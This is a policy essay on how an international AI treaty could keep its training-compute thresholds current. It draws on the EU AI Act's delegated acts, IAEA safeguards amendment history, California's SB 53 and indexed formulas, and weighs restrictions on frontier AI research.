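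Article 51(3) of the European Union's AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole. It must consult experts from the member states. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, then has three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. The Commission could misuse this power by raising the threshold to spare a favoured company, or by leaving it unchanged under industry pressure, since the Act has no formula for determining when a change is overdue.

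A treaty could give a similar power to its technical body and let a majority of members object. But France has accepted being outvoted in the Council on many subjects, while the United States and China have accepted nothing comparable on AI. They would probably insist on the principle in the IAEA's paragraph 112, under which an addition binds only the states that accept it. Members would then have different limits.

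The IAEA's small quantities protocols, which suspend most safeguards duties for states with very little nuclear material, show how long such differences can last. In 2005 the Board decided that the standard text was a weakness in the safeguards system and tightened it, but each state with an old protocol had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters. Rockwood and colleagues found that 36 states had neither amended nor cancelled their old protocols by March 2019.

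The Additional Protocol includes a procedure for keeping its definitions current. Its two annexes list activities and equipment that states must report, and under Article 16 the Board can amend them on the advice of a working group of experts. An amendment takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol. Yet by 2019 the Board had never convened the working group, so the lists still dated from the 1990s, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group had reached the thirteenth version of the list from which one of them derived. The Secretariat had proposed a review in 2006, but the committee that considered it reached no agreement. Rockwood and colleagues blame resistance led by Iran, which the Agency had just found in breach of its safeguards agreement, and distrust left over from the misuse of intelligence before the invasion of Iraq. A quick amendment procedure is therefore of little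 use if nobody is held accountable for failing to start it.

A fixed review date removes the need for anyone to start the process. California's SB 53, for instance, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier developer", though the legislature still has to make the change. In a treaty, a state that benefited from the existing limit could refuse to agree at the review, and developers could hurry to finish large runs before the date. The parties could address the refusal by agreeing in advance what happens if the review fails. For example, if the limit automatically fell by half, a state that wanted a looser rule would have a reason to negotiate.

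The parties need to agree to an indexed formula only once, when they sign. The simplest version fixes the annual rate in the treaty, but any error then compounds. If the treaty assumes a threefold annual change and the true change is sixfold, the limit will be eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would make it eight times too low, so it would cover many people who pose no danger. American export controls contain a cruder version, in which the transistor limit that helps manufacturers show a chip is exempt rises in steps that officials set in advance.

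A better formula would use a measured rate of progress in training methods. Each year, a laboratory trusted by the parties could train small reference models with the best known methods and record how many operations they needed to reach a fixed set of scores. The limit would change in proportion to that number. Companies and governments could distort the measurement by keeping their best methods secret, which would make progress look slower than it was and leave the limit too high. They could also disagree over which tests to use, because a method may greatly improve a model's mathematics but barely improve its other abilities.

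For an agreement meant to hold capability constant, the most workable clause would lower the limit every year by a measured rate, cap each reduction so that one disputed result could not change the limit too much, and keep the thirty-day procedure for a sudden breakthrough. The parties would also need to agree on a floor, such as one H100-equivalent, below which the formula would not apply. Once the limit reached that floor, the original approach of leaving small clusters unmonitored would no longer work.

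### Restricting research to slow the ageing

The draft treaty also tries to slow the technical progress that makes its definitions outdated. Besides limiting training, it would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development and research that could undermine verification. A method for training efficiently over slow internet connections might fall into both categories. The authors describe these restrictions as narrowly targeted, and would verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means.

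Restrictions on research would be valuable even if they only partly succeeded. If progress is threefold a year, the 16-chip limit has to fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. If the restrictions cut that rate to one and a half times a year, the same fall would take almost seven years.

A serious but limited objection is that research is hard to detect. A new algorithm may begin as a page of mathematics and a few small experiments, and the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could run about 50 experiments a year, each using 10^22 FLOP, without permission. But many methods that work on small models fail on large ones. To find out whether a method scales, a developer would need a larger run, which would need approval under the draft.

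The research the rule covers is also hard to define. A technique that halves the cost of training a hospital's diagnostic model may do the same for a general one. Researchers working on safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to answer, and it also helped turn language models into successful products. A short list of banned topics would leave gaps, while a long one would stop much of ordinary computer science, including work that might make advanced AI safer. A cheating government could also learn from a precise list which ideas experts consider most promising.

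Nuclear safeguards offer little precedent here, because the Additional Protocol makes states declare some research but forbids none. A government with the power to ban topics and question scientists could use that power against its critics, and in democracies a ban on publishing would probably face court challenges. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement as a whole creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect less abuse than if AI development continues on its present course.

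A ban could also make it harder to measure how quickly the limit becomes outdated. Outsiders estimate the rate of progress largely from published models and papers. If open publication stopped while a few governments continued in secret, the visible rate would fall and a limit indexed to it would stay too high. The trusted laboratory would therefore need permission to keep looking for more efficient training methods, under guard, and the treaty would have to specify who may see its findings.
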